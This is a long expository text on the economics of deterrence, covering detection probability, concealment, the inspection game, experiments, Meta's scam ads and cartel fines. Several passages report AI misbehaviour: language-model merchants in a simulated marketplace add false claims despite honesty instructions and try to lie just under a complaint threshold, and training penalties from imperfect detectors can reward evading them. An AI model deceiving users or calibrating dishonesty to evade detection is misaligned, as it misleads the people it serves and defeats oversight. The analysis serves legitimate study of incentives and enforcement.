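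Detection also varies from one person to another. Eide's *Economics of Criminal Behavior* (1997) notes that some people are better at concealing an offense, and some defend themselves better in court or hire better lawyers. If the gain is 10, a penalty of 29 deters people who are caught 35 percent of the time, but deterring people who are caught 5 percent of the time takes a penalty above 200. If the aim is to prohibit the act, the enforcer can apply the larger penalty to everyone. But if the aim is to price an act that does 10 of harm, a fine of 200 makes the first group pay 70 on average, seven times the harm.

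In *Optimal Sanctions When the Probability of Apprehension Varies Among Individuals*, the legal economists Lucian Bebchuk and Louis Kaplow find that Becker's argument for the highest possible fine and little detection is sure to hold only if the authority knows, before it spends anything on investigation, how hard each person is to catch. If it learns this only after an arrest, or never, a lower fine with more detection may be better.

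### Misjudging the chance of detection

An agent acts on its own estimate of p, which can be wrong even when detection is uniform. In *Optimal Sanctions When Individuals Are Imperfectly Informed About the Probability of Apprehension*, Bebchuk and Kaplow (1992) ask whether most people would know that the chance of a ticket is 2.74 percent for double-parking and 0.89 percent for speeding. They assume that people's estimates are right on average, but that some individuals guess too high and others too low.

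In their example, an act causes harm of 10. The government can set a fine of 500 and catch 2 percent of offenders, or set a fine of 100 and catch 10 percent. The true expected penalty is 10 either way. Suppose half the population overestimates the chance of detection by one percentage point and the other half underestimates it by one point. People then think the expected penalty is either 15 or 5 under the first policy, and either 11 or 9 under the second. The same error has five times the effect when the fine is five times as large, so the policy with more detection brings behavior closer to what the government intended. If that improvement is worth more than the extra inspectors cost, the maximum fine is no longer the best one.

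Their result holds if the error, as a fraction of p, falls as detection rises, even when the error itself grows. In the example, people could misjudge a detection rate of 10 percent by almost five percentage points, and the second policy would still do better.

Bebchuk and Kaplow are concerned with pricing, where deterring too much is also a mistake. For a prohibition, only underestimates of detection matter, but they can greatly increase the penalty needed. Suppose the gain is 10 and some people underestimate the probability of detection by one percentage point. If the true probability is 10 percent, the penalty must rise from 100 to about 111 to deter them. At 2 percent, it must double from 500 to 1,000. At 1 percent, they believe they will never be caught, and no penalty deters them.

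An agent that learns only from experience will often make this mistake. Suppose the warehouse robot gains 100 by crossing the walkway, and the floor sensor now registers only one crossing in a hundred. The designer sets the penalty at 15,000, so that crossing loses 50 on average. The chance that the first 50 crossings all go unpenalized is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 percent. A robot with that history has gained 5,000 and lost nothing, so its experience favors crossing. A penalty of 300 that follows half of all crossings has the same expected penalty per crossing, but the chance that the first seven all go unpenalized is below 1 percent.

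Making the penalty larger doesn't make it arrive sooner. On average, the first penalty comes at the hundredth crossing when p is 1 percent and at the second when p is 50 percent, so even a robot that stops for good after one penalty makes an average of 99 unpenalized crossings in the first case and one in the second. A program that trains for millions of steps will receive the rare penalty many times and can learn the average penalty per crossing, so rarity matters less in long training than in short training. The crossings made while learning are harmless in a simulator but not in a real warehouse.

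Learning from a limited number of trials also produces the pattern of errors that Bebchuk and Kaplow's result requires. An agent that estimates p from n violations has a typical error, as a fraction of p, of

√((1 − p)/(pn)).

With 50 violations, the standard error of an agent's estimate of p is about 140 percent of the true value when p is 1 percent, and 14 percent when p is 50 percent. At the lower rate, the agent has a 60 percent chance of concluding that p is zero and a 31 percent chance of concluding that it is 2 percent, twice the true rate. Bebchuk and Kaplow had suggested studying estimates based on limited observations as one way to find out how much their result matters. By this calculation, it matters most at the very low detection rates that follow from Becker's argument.

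### Certainty and severity in studies of crime

In the formula pF, raising the chance of punishment by 10 percent has exactly the same effect as raising its size by 10 percent. Research on crime mostly finds that raising the chance deters more. Eide's survey concluded that most studies supported a deterrent effect for the probability of punishment and, to a lesser degree, for its severity. Twenty years later, Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, found considerable evidence that crime responds to police and far less evidence that it responds to the severity of sanctions.

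Older studies are poor evidence on this question. Researchers in the 1960s and 1970s mostly compared American states, and Nagin points out that crime rates and punishments affect each other, so these comparisons can't separate cause from effect. They also can't distinguish people deterred by the threat of prison from people who commit no crimes because they are already in prison. Better studies use sudden changes in punishment that are unrelated to the crime rate.

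In Florida, offenders move from juvenile to adult courts at 18, and punishment becomes much harsher. Using individual crime histories, David Lee and Justin McCrary found a drop in offending at that age so small that it could easily have been chance. Randi Hjalmarsson found in a national survey that young men's average estimate of their chance of going to jail for stealing a car rose by 5.2 percentage points when they legally became adults, but she found no convincing sign that they committed fewer crimes. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, also had no apparent effect on homicide.

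California's "three strikes" law did deter some crime. It threatens people who have two convictions for serious felonies with 25 years or more in prison for a third. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared people who had two such convictions with people who had been tried for a second serious felony but convicted of a lesser offense. The two groups were similar in age, race and time already served, but arrests were about 20 percent lower in the group that faced the third strike. The extra years in prison probably cost far more than the prevented crimes would have.

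Short punishments can be very effective when they are nearly certain. In a randomized trial by David Weisburd and colleagues, people who owed court-ordered fines were much more likely to pay when they faced an imminent threat of even a short jail stay. Nagin infers that the first few days or months of punishment deter a good deal and that adding years to a long sentence deters very little. That would largely explain why the evidence that severity deters is weak, since most of the changes researchers have studied lengthened already serious punishments.

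The evidence on police is more consistent. When the terrorism alert level rose in Washington, D.C., in 2002 and 2003, police presence around the National Mall increased by roughly half, according to anecdotal reports, and crime there fell. After the German occupiers of Denmark arrested the country's entire police force in 1944, robbery rose sharply, while fraud, which visible patrols do less to prevent, changed less. Estimates in *The Effect of Police on Crime* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2013), which cover medium and large American cities from 1960 to 2010, imply that a police force 10 percent larger reduces the total cost of crime by about 5 percent.

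Nagin concludes that the certainty of apprehension is what deters crime. Punishment follows only if the police catch someone, a prosecutor brings charges, a court convicts and a judge imposes a sentence, and nearly all of the evidence concerns the first step. The p in the formula is the probability that all four steps happen, but the research doesn't show that raising conviction rates would deter crime as well as adding patrols does.

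These findings could still fit the formula. Arrest itself harms people, who can lose their job or the respect of their family. If that loss is S, the expected penalty is p(S + F). With S at 300 and F at 100, a 10 percent increase in p raises the expected penalty by 10 percent, while a 10 percent increase in F raises it by only 2.5 percent. Police officers on the street also make crimes harder to carry out, which lowers the expected gain. Neither explanation applies fully to firms that pay fines, and both apply even less to programs that receive numerical penalties, for which S is zero unless a designer adds it. Misjudging rare events could affect individuals, firms and programs.

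### Spending on concealment

So far the agent's actions have not affected p. Malik's *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (1990) models offenders who can spend money to reduce their chance of being caught and fined. A larger fine gives them more reason to do so. This spending produces nothing of value, so a fine below the maximum may be better even when fines cost the government nothing to impose.

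Suppose a factory gains 10 from a violation that inspectors catch 20 percent of the time, and that it can spend 6 on concealment to reduce that chance to 5 percent. If the fine is F, concealment lowers the expected fine by 0.15F, so it is worth buying once F exceeds 40.

| Fine | Cost of violating openly | Cost of violating with concealment | What the factory does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 | 7.5 | Violates openly |
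| 60 | 12 | 9 | Violates and conceals it |
| 90 | 18 | 10.5 | Complies |

Any fine above 50 would have stopped the factory if it could not conceal violations, but because it can, the fine must exceed 80. Doubling the fine from 30 to 60 prevents no violations. Instead, the factory starts wasting 6 to conceal each one, which reduces detection from 20 percent to 5 percent and halves the fines that the government collects. The number of cases the government records falls by three quarters, just as it would if most factories had begun to comply.

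If concealing a violation costs c and lowers the probability of detection from p to p′, the fine has to exceed both g/p and (g − c)/p′, where g is the gain from the violation. When c is at least as large as g, concealment is never profitable, so the fine only has to exceed g/p. An enforcer can therefore make a moderate fine sufficient by making violations expensive to hide.

The threshold can become very high if the agent can keep buying more concealment. Suppose the factory's chance of detection starts at 20 percent and halves with each additional 2 it spends on concealment. The factory spends more on concealment as the fine rises, so its total cost of violating grows only with the logarithm of the fine. It complies once the fine passes about 170. If each additional 1 halves the chance of detection, the fine must pass about 2,700.

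A penalty can even increase the conduct it is meant to reduce if agents can conceal that conduct. Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026), in *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, model writers who face a penalty if a detector flags their work as machine-written. Writers can do more of the work themselves or spend resources removing the features that the detector looks for. Some of these features also make the writing worse, so relying on the machine has fewer drawbacks once a writer removes them. Under some conditions, a large enough penalty leads some writers to use the machine more. Similarly, penalizing a program during training whenever an imperfect detector flags it can reward evading the detector as well as complying.

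### Dishonesty that survives false complaints

Enforcers also penalize agents that did nothing wrong, and protecting those agents can leave some violations unpenalized, however large the penalty. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, studied this in a simulated online marketplace where language models act as merchants. Each model sees some of a product's true features, writes a listing, and can attract buyers by adding false claims. Under competitive pressure, the models often added false claims even when instructed to be honest.

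The platform in the simulation can't check merchants' claims and sees only complaints, which come from some misled buyers and, by mistake, some satisfied ones. Complaints lower a merchant's star rating, which reduces sales, and these lost sales are the penalty. When the platform used a strong penalty proportional to all complaints, honest merchants kept only 91 percent of their sales. Yang and colleagues therefore have the platform ignore complaints up to a threshold slightly above the usual rate of mistaken ones, and honest merchants then keep all their sales.

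A calculating merchant can lie just enough to stay at the threshold. Let f be the share of its added claims that are false, p_det the chance that a misled buyer complains, and p_false the chance that a satisfied buyer complains. For a merchant whose reputation gives it the widest reach, the complaint rate is

p_det f + p_false(1 − f).

If the platform forgives complaints up to (1 + m)p_false, where m is a safety margin, the merchant can set the two expressions equal and solve for f:

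f* = m p_false/(p_det − p_false).

Some dishonesty, f*, remains however large the fine. The size of the penalty doesn't appear in the formula because a merchant at the threshold pays none. A larger fine could make up for false positives in the factory's case, but here only a better complaint signal or a smaller margin reduces f*.

In the study's basic setting, 5 percent of satisfied buyers complain and the margin is one half. If 30 percent of misled buyers complain, the merchant can falsify 10 percent of its added claims without penalty. If only 10 percent complain, it can falsify half of them, and at 7.5 percent it can falsify them all. Yang and colleagues measured the harm to buyers from a merchant that follows this strategy perfectly. The harm was 0.023 in the basic setting, 0.088 when the share of misled buyers who complain fell to 30 percent, and 0.125 when the share of satisfied buyers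 who complain rose to 20 percent.

The language models judged the threshold much worse than a perfect calculator would. When told to stay just within it, they made between 47 and 77 percent of their added claims false, and their ratings collapsed. The four models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so stronger ones may judge the threshold better.

Detection in this marketplace also varies with reputation, because buyers check a trusted merchant's claims less carefully. The study estimates that under a flat penalty, the expected penalty for a lie is less than a quarter as large for the most trusted merchants as for the least trusted. Yang and colleagues correct for this by making the penalty per complaint up to 4.6 times as severe for merchants with high ratings. This again applies g/p, with a separate p for each level of reputation. But the platform has to assume how quickly detection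 falls as trust rises, because it can't tell from complaints alone how many misled buyers stayed silent.

Lower ratings and sales barely changed how much the merchants fabricated until they connected the penalty with their own conduct. Fabrication fell sharply only when the researchers followed each drop in rating with a short note telling the merchant to reconsider whatever might have caused it. Unrelated advice at the same moments had no effect. Yang and colleagues plausibly attribute the change to self-interest, but the note also supplied some of the reasoning that a self-interested merchant would need to do for itself. The improvement faded when ratings recovered, unless the note stayed in front of the merchants for the rest of the run. Even then, 16 to 20 percent of the claims added by the two models that had lied most were false.

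## When the inspector also chooses

Inspectors adjust to how factories behave, just as a factory that dumps only at night is adjusting to how inspectors work. An inspector who visits a hundred clean factories in a row has good reason to make fewer visits. The probability of detecting a violation then depends on how common violations are, so a larger penalty may lower that probability by making violations rarer.

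### The inspection game

The inspection game is a simple model of this situation. A factory chooses whether to dump and an inspector chooses whether to visit, without seeing each other's choice. The factory gains g = 100 by dumping but loses F = 400 if the inspector visits. The inspector loses c = 20 by visiting and gains b = 100 by catching a violation, perhaps as credit toward a promotion. Every visit to a dumping factory ends in a penalty, so the detection probability is the probability of a visit.

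| | Inspector visits | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Factory dumps | Factory −300, inspector 80 | Factory 100, inspector 0 |
| Factory complies | Factory 0, inspector −20 | Factory 0, inspector 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the inspector always visits, the factory complies. The inspector then gains nothing from visiting and stops, so the factory starts dumping again. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) compares this to a penalty kick in soccer. The goalkeeper wants to dive to the side the kicker chooses, and the kicker wants to shoot to the side the goalkeeper leaves open, so each has to be unpredictable.

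In a mixed strategy, a player chooses among actions with fixed probabilities. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own. If both players mix at equilibrium, each must be indifferent between its two actions, since a player that preferred one would choose it every time. That condition is enough to find the probabilities.

Let y be the probability of a visit. A factory that dumps expects g − yF, and a factory that complies gets zero. The two are equal when

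y = g/F = 100/400 = 25 percent.

Let x be the probability of a violation. An inspector who visits expects xb − c, and one who stays away gets zero. The two are equal when

x = c/b = 20/100 = 20 percent.

The violation rate depends only on the inspector's costs and rewards, and the inspection rate depends only on the factory's gain and penalty. Oddly, changing F therefore changes the inspection rate but not the violation rate.

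| Penalty | Inspections per 1,000 opportunities | Violations | Violations caught | Expected penalty per violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 500 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 400 | 250 | 200 | 50 | 100 |
| 800 | 125 | 200 | 25 | 100 |
| 4,000 | 25 | 200 | 5 | 100 |

Doubling the penalty halves the number of inspections and leaves the number of violations unchanged, because inspectors cut back until the expected penalty again equals the gain from a violation.

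To reduce violations, the government has to lower the cost of a visit, c, or raise the value of a catch to the inspector, b. If a cheaper test lowers c to 10, violations fall to 10 percent, while inspections stay at 25 percent. If a visit costs more than a catch is worth, the inspector never visits and the factory always dumps, whatever the penalty.

### Tsebelis's case against Becker

The political scientist George Tsebelis concluded from this game that it is a mistake to treat a rational opponent as if it were nature. In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989), he calls this mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy and considers the economic theory of crime an example. He contrasts someone without an umbrella deciding whether to go out when it may rain with a driver in a hurry deciding whether to speed when the police may be patrolling. The chance of rain doesn't depend on how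 many people go out, but police patrol more when more people speed.

Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, argues that under a wide variety of conditions a more severe penalty leaves crime unchanged at equilibrium and reduces enforcement. A government that wants less crime should therefore change the payoffs of the police. Spengler (2012), in *Endogenising Detection in an Asymmetric Penalties Corruption Game*, points out that tax economists had built a similar model by 1986.

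The charge is only partly fair to Becker, whose government chooses both the fine F and the detection probability p. But Becker's government then keeps to its choice even if hardly anyone offends, so it can deter more offenses by raising F and holding p steady. In Tsebelis's game this isn't possible, because inspectors reduce p on their own whenever F goes up.

Tsebelis's result also describes only where behavior settles. Chiarini and Marzano (2016), in *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?*, outline how it gets there: a larger penalty first reduces violations, the police notice and enforce the law less, and offenders then return. If the police take years to notice the drop, violations stay lower for those years.

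### Changing the payoffs

In the basic game, a catch is worth the same to the inspector whether the fine is 400 or 4,000. Chiarini and Marzano think this is unrealistic, and use a tax game in which the agency collects the fines. A taxpayer owes T and, if caught evading, pays T plus a fine of dT. An audit costs the agency c. In equilibrium, the agency audits with probability 1/(1 + d), and the taxpayer evades with probability

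c/(T(1 + d)).

If the tax T is 1,000, an audit costs 100 and the fine equals the tax, 5 percent of taxpayers evade and the agency audits half of all taxpayers. If the fine is three times the tax, evasion falls to 2.5 percent and audits fall to 25 percent. The larger fine reduces audits, but it also makes each audit that catches an evader more valuable, so the agency is willing to audit even when evasion is rarer.

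A salaried inspector whose promotion depends on the number of cases gets nothing extra from a larger fine, so Chiarini and Marzano go too far when they say that the payoffs in a crime game can never be independent. Letting inspectors share in the fines would restore the deterrent effect of larger fines, but it would also give inspectors a reason to fine factories that had done nothing wrong.

Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, breaks the payoffs into their parts and rebuilds the game from empirical findings. In the rebuilt game, the severity of punishment may affect offending, but its effect is less certain than that of prevention programs that reward people for having no criminal record. This comparison holds only if the authority keeps enforcement at the same level, and Tsebelis expects the authority to change it.

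### Why anyone would mix

A more basic objection is that inspectors and factory managers don't choose at random. At the equilibrium, a factory does equally well by dumping, complying or mixing the two, so it has no particular reason to mix them in the proportions the equilibrium requires. Chiarini and Marzano adopt the game theorist John Harsanyi's 1973 answer. Each player knows something about its own situation that the other can't see, such as how full the factory's tanks are or how busy the inspector is that morning. Each makes a definite choice based on this information, but the choice looks random to the opponent.

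This makes the equilibrium easier to believe but does not by itself restore the penalty's effect. As the private differences shrink, the frequencies approach those of the original game. Suppose factories' gains are spread evenly between 90 and 110 and inspectors' costs between 18 and 22. Doubling the penalty from 400 to 800 then lowers the violation rate only from 19.1 to 18.5 percent.

Large differences in gains and costs do matter. If gains range from 0 to 200 and costs from 0 to 40, with the same averages as before, doubling the penalty lowers violations from 17 to 9 percent. As violations become rarer, the inspectors with the highest costs stop visiting, while those with lower costs continue. The inspection rate therefore falls by less than half, from 42 to 23 percent. Differences among factories alone would not have this effect, because inspectors with identical costs would still cut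 back until one factory in five was dumping.

### More than two actions or two players

The economists Jack Hirshleifer and Eric Rasmusen named Tsebelis's result the Payoff Irrelevance Proposition. Their paper *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?* (1992) shows that when both sides choose at the same time, the result holds only if they pick from a few separate options and the change in payoffs is small enough. If a factory can choose any amount of dumping and an inspector any amount of effort, each can settle on a definite level, and penalties affect those levels.

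Tsebelis replied with a model in which even large changes in the penalty have no effect. Franckx (2002), in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*, largely reconciles the two sides with a model in which a factory can choose among several levels of compliance, each with its own fine. The fines determine which levels the factory randomizes between, but not how often it chooses each.

Suppose that full treatment of the waste costs the factory 100, partial treatment costs 40 and no treatment costs nothing. A visit still costs the inspector 20. Catching a factory is worth 100 to the inspector if it treated nothing, but only 10 if it treated part of its waste. The fine for no treatment is 400. If the fine for partial treatment is 100, the factory treats part of its waste 89 percent of the time and none of it 11 percent of the time. Raising the fine for partial treatment to 200 doesn't change these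 percentages. Above 240, partial treatment is no longer worthwhile, so the factory treats all of its waste 80 percent of the time and none of it 20 percent of the time.

The larger fine has produced a lot of full compliance, but it has also nearly doubled completely untreated dumping. The inspector stops visiting if the average catch is worth less than 20 to them. With partial offenders gone, only more serious offenders can make up that value. Franckx finds that when both sides randomize, no fine is large enough to guarantee that individuals comply.

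Adding a third player can make a larger penalty harmful. In Spengler's game, someone may bribe an official, the official may or may not return the favor, and an inspector may or may not look. When all three randomize, the inspection rate must leave the official indifferent between returning the favor and not, so it depends on the official's penalty and not on the briber's. If the government raises the briber's penalty, the inspection rate stays the same, and officials must return the favor more often for people to remain willing to offer bribes. More corrupt deals then go through, even though fewer people offer bribes. Raising the official's penalty for returning the favor reduces the number of completed deals.

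### Committing to an inspection rate

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's other objection is that penalties do affect crime if the policy-maker moves first and potential offenders respond. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this leadership, meaning that the inspector announces a strategy and is bound by it.

Rasmusen (2006), in *Mixing*, shows how valuable this is with a tax agency that gains 4 whenever it prevents or catches cheating. Obeying the law costs a taxpayer 1. Suppose an audit costs the agency 2 and the fine is 10. If both sides choose at once, the agency audits 10 percent of taxpayers and half of them cheat, which leaves the agency with 2 per taxpayer on average. If it commits in advance to auditing a random 10 percent, nobody cheats and it gets 3.80. The audit rate is the same in both cases, but in the second one taxpayers know that the agency will not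 audit less when they obey. (At exactly 10 percent they are indifferent, and Rasmusen assumes that they obey.)

The same is true of the factory. An inspector bound to visit 26 percent of the time imposes an expected penalty of 104 against a gain of 100, so every violation stops. With a penalty of 800, a rate of 13 percent is enough. In general, an inspection rate slightly above g/F stops all violations, and a larger penalty lowers the rate needed. Becker's argument for large fines therefore works again when the inspector is bound to a rate.

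This commitment is hard to keep. At 26 percent, the inspector makes 260 visits per 1,000 opportunities, spends 5,200 and catches no one. An inspector free to reconsider would stop visiting, and factories that expected this would start dumping. Repeated contact may help, because an inspector who meets the same factories every year has some reason to build a reputation for inspecting. In the debate that followed Tsebelis's first article, William Bianco argued that the game should be modeled as repeated.

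Commitment can also reverse Tsebelis's policy advice. Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime. Another Surprising Result from the Inspection Game*, finds that when the inspector moves first, stronger incentives to enforce the law increase violations.

The factory example shows one way this could happen if the inspector's superiors also deduct 50 for every violation, caught or not. Committing to a 26 percent inspection rate stops all dumping and loses the inspector 5.20 per opportunity. At 24 percent, every factory dumps and the inspector catches about a quarter of them. If a catch is worth 100, the lower rate loses the inspector 30.80 per opportunity, so the inspector chooses 26 percent and no factory dumps. If a catch is worth 300, the lower rate earns the inspector 17.20, so the inspector chooses 24 percent and every factory dumps. If the inspector couldn't commit to a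 rate, raising the reward from 100 to 300 would instead reduce violations from 20 percent to about 7. The superiors should therefore reward compliance when the inspector can commit, and catches otherwise.

### Laboratory experiments

Rauhut and Junker tested the basic prediction in two experiments with a total of 196 people at the University of Leipzig. The subjects first earned money in a quiz. In each of 30 rounds, the computer put them into new groups of two potential thieves and two inspectors. Each potential thief could take money from the other, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each inspector watched one potential thief and could pay 5 points to inspect, earning 10 for a detected theft. The punishment was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. One experiment began with the low punishment and the other with the high one.

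The game predicts that 50 percent of subjects steal under either punishment, because c/b is 5/10. It also predicts that inspections fall from 83 to 20 percent. The observed ranges in the table cover the middle half of the rounds in each experiment.

| | Punishment of 6 | Punishment of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Theft, predicted | 50% | 50% |
| Theft, low punishment first | 54–66% | 33–46% |
| Theft, high punishment first | 64–72% | 44–52% |
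| Inspection, predicted | 83% | 20% |
| Inspection, low punishment first | 48–56% | 31–40% |
| Inspection, high punishment first | 54–64% | 42–56% |

The larger punishment reduced inspections, as Tsebelis expected, but by much less than predicted, and it clearly reduced theft. Neither group optimized very well. A successful theft gained 5 points. With a punishment of 6 and inspections at about 55 percent, a thief lost 3.3 points on average, so a player maximizing points would have stolen every time. With a punishment of 25 and inspections at about 40 percent, the average loss rose to 10 points, and the same player would never have stolen. Actual theft fell by much less than that.

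Rauhut and Junker then simulated players who combined calculation with chance. Purely calculating players reproduced the prediction, with theft averaging 50 percent under both punishments. Players whose decisions were about half random came close to the human results. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters people because their rationality is limited. If so, two good optimizers facing each other would behave more as Tsebelis predicts than these subjects did. But Rauhut and Junker acknowledge that the result depends on the kind of randomness in the simulation. The 15 rounds at each punishment may also have been too few, since Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, found that people learn only slowly in this game. Inspections might have fallen further with more rounds.

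Tsebelis's advice about the police held up better when tested. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, ran a similar experiment with 200 people but changed the inspectors' incentives instead of the punishment. Stronger incentives reduced theft, as predicted. They also increased inspections, which should have stayed the same under the theory.

### Learning by imitation

Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, replace rational players with citizens and inspectors who copy others doing better than themselves. In very large populations, crime and inspection rise and fall in endless cycles, and the average crime rate over a cycle is still c/b, whatever the penalty. In smaller populations, one of the two behaviors in each group eventually disappears by chance, and the penalty affects which one survives.

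The main simulations had 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, with half of the citizens offending at the start. Crime nearly always died out when the penalty was very large. It also died out when the penalty was barely above the gain, and was most likely to take over at penalties in between. A very large penalty works because punished offenders change their behavior quickly while inspectors change theirs slowly, so crime disappears before the inspectors relax. A light penalty works because the cycles come close to a point where every inspector inspects. Once they all do, they have no one to copy who doesn't inspect, so they keep inspecting.

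Both results depend on the rule that a behavior never returns once nobody practices it. A real factory manager can think of dumping, and a real agency can cut its inspections, without copying anyone. The inspectors' slowness also comes from the model, which scales everyone's chance of switching by the largest payoff difference in the game. The simulations are therefore weak support for very large penalties, but they do show that it matters how quickly each side adjusts. When there are very few inspectors, they adjust so fast that the penalty doesn't matter. If crime starts below c/b, they soon stop inspecting and everyone offends.

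### What holds the inspection rate in place

Whether a larger penalty helps depends on what determines the inspection rate. The table uses the original factory, which gains 100 by dumping, and an inspector who pays 20 per visit.

| How the inspection rate is set | Violations at F = 400 | Violations at F = 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector chooses freely and earns 100 per catch | 20% | 20% |
| Inspector chooses freely and earns a quarter of the fine | 20% | 10% |
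| Inspector earns 100 per catch, but the budget covers at most 15% of opportunities | 100% | 20% |
| A law or an automatic meter fixes the rate at 15% | 100% | 0% |

Even in Tsebelis's game, the size of the penalty matters when the inspection budget is tight. At a penalty of 400, inspectors would have to visit 25 percent of the time to make dumping unprofitable. Their budget doesn't allow that, so every factory dumps. At 800, they need to visit only 12.5 percent of the time, and violations fall to 20 percent. Raising the penalty to 4,000 doesn't reduce violations further, because inspectors can then visit less often. To remove the remaining violations, the agency has to use its whole budget every year, even when it finds nothing.

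Legislators can fix the number of inspections by law and require a public lottery to choose the sites. But after years of clean reports, the legislature may cut the inspection budget. The inspection game then continues, with inspection levels changing from one budget to the next.

Automatic checks are harder to relax. Once paid for, a meter on an outflow pipe or a sensor in a warehouse floor keeps measuring at the same rate however rare violations become. But if a person has to follow up each alarm, that person faces the same choice as the inspector. As violations become rarer, a larger share of the alarms are false, so following them up becomes less worthwhile. A larger penalty is most reliable when the measurement triggers it automatically.

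## Corporate fines compared with the gains from violation

Outsiders can rarely put numbers into the inequality for a real company. They learn the fine when the regulator announces it and can sometimes estimate the gain, but they almost never find out what the company expected. In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters published some of Meta's expectations, based on internal company documents. His reporting won a Pulitzer Prize.

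### Meta's scam advertisements

Late in 2024, Meta's staff projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10 percent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. These included scam ads with higher legal risk, such as those falsely claiming to come from a known brand or public figure, which earned $3.5 billion every six months. Meta was certain it would be fined for scam ads and expected fines of up to $1 billion. In a November 2024 document, staff concluded that six months of revenue from the riskier ads almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement.

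If the fine is certain, p is 1 and the expected penalty is at most $1 billion, against revenue of $3.5 billion in half a year. The gain, g, is smaller than the revenue because Meta sells advertising space by auction. When it removes a scam ad, the next bidder takes the space and pays somewhat less, so g is the difference between the two payments, plus whatever Meta saves by vetting advertisers less strictly. A $1 billion penalty for six months of these ads is enough only if g is below 29 percent of the revenue. If the same penalty covers three years of ads at the same rate, g has to be below 5 percent. Meta's operating margin in the third quarter of 2025 was 40 percent, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026), but that is an average for the whole business and doesn't account for replacement ads. The expected fines were therefore probably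 smaller than the gain.

In the first half of 2025, Meta also barred the team that vetted questionable advertisers from taking actions that would lose more than 0.15 percent of total revenue, or about $135 million. This limit equaled 4 percent of what the riskier scam ads earned in six months, and it included revenue lost from honest ads blocked by mistake. Tom Uren, a cybersecurity analyst, remarks in *Reuters Blows Lid on Meta's Fraud Profit Scandal* (2025) that a company willing to give up only $135 million will not solve a $16 billion problem.

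Meta varied its enforcement against banned ads with the risk of regulatory action. In October 2024, executives presented chief executive Mark Zuckerberg with a plan to concentrate enforcement on countries where they feared such action was near. Meta was able to reduce these ads quickly when it chose to. In China, a special team cut banned content's share of advertising revenue from 19 to 9 percent in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back at about 16 percent.

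Meta disputes much of this. Its spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the documents gave a selective view, that the 10 percent estimate was too high because it included many legitimate ads, and that the 0.15 percent figure was a projection, not a hard limit. He denied that Meta's policy was to act only when forced, and said user reports of scam ads had fallen 58 percent over 18 months. He also said the China team was always meant to be temporary. Meta's targets did call for the share of revenue from ads it bans to fall, but slowly, from 10.1 percent in 2024 to 5.8 percent in 2027.

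Meta bans an advertiser only when its software is at least 95 percent certain of fraud, and penalizes suspects below that threshold by charging them more for ads. Stone said that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly less ad revenue. Uren objects that Meta profits from the penalty, which gives it a reason to keep the suspects as customers. He supports a proposal by Rob Leathern, a former Facebook product manager, to make platforms hand over whatever they earn from scam ads. This remedy, called disgorgement, would leave Meta with the money from any scam ads that nobody identified. It could still remove most of the gain, because Meta's systems already label many scam ads as suspicious.

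### How authorities calculate cartel fines

Economists have better estimates of the gain from cartels, in which competing firms agree to raise prices or share out customers. The main measure is the overcharge, which is how much more the cartel charges than competing firms would have. Economists can estimate it from prices before and after the cartel, or from prices in similar markets where firms competed.

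The US federal Sentencing Guidelines assume that price-fixing gains a firm about 10 percent of the selling price and harms buyers by more than that, so they set the base fine at 20 percent of the firm's affected sales over the life of the cartel. The court then multiplies this figure by between 0.75 and 4, depending on the firm's culpability, which reflects factors such as its size, record and cooperation. The Sherman Act, the main US cartel law, caps a company's fine at $100 million, but if prosecutors prove the gain or the loss, the fine can exceed the cap and reach twice that amount. Customers can also sue for three times their losses.

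The European Commission takes a share of the firm's affected sales in the last full year of the cartel, usually between 15 and 20 percent, and multiplies it by the number of years. It adds an entry fee of 15 to 25 percent of one year's sales, so that even a short cartel is expensive. It then adjusts the sum for aggravating and mitigating circumstances and caps it at 10 percent of the firm's worldwide turnover in the previous year. The first firm to report a cartel can escape the fine entirely under either system.

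Take a firm that sells €100 million of a cartelized product each year for six years, and gains 10 percent of that, or €10 million a year. At a rate of 16 percent for both parts, the Commission's fine is 16 × 6 + 16 = €112 million, against a total gain of €60 million. If the firm's worldwide turnover is €2 billion, the cap is €200 million and has no effect. But if the firm sells nothing else, its turnover is €100 million and the cap reduces the fine to €10 million, which is one year's gain. The cap therefore protects specialized firms most, and they are the ones whose profits depend most heavily on the cartel. (The American formula gives a base fine of 120 million for the same firm, before the multiplier and the statutory limit.)

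### How often authorities catch cartels

Economists can't count the cartels that authorities never found, so they estimate the yearly chance of detection from how long the known ones lasted. If that chance is the same every year, a higher chance means that authorities find cartels sooner. An average age of seven years at discovery suggests a yearly chance of about one in seven.

Peter Bryant and Woodrow Eckard used a more careful version of this reasoning in *Price Fixing*, a 1991 study of 184 American cases from 1961 to 1988. They modeled cartels as starting and ending at random and estimated a 13 to 17 percent chance of detection each year. In their 2008 paper, *Cartels: The Probability of Getting Caught in the European Union*, Emmanuel Combe, Constance Monnier and Renaud Legal applied the method to cartels that the European Commission had punished since 1969 and estimated a yearly chance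 of about 13 percent.

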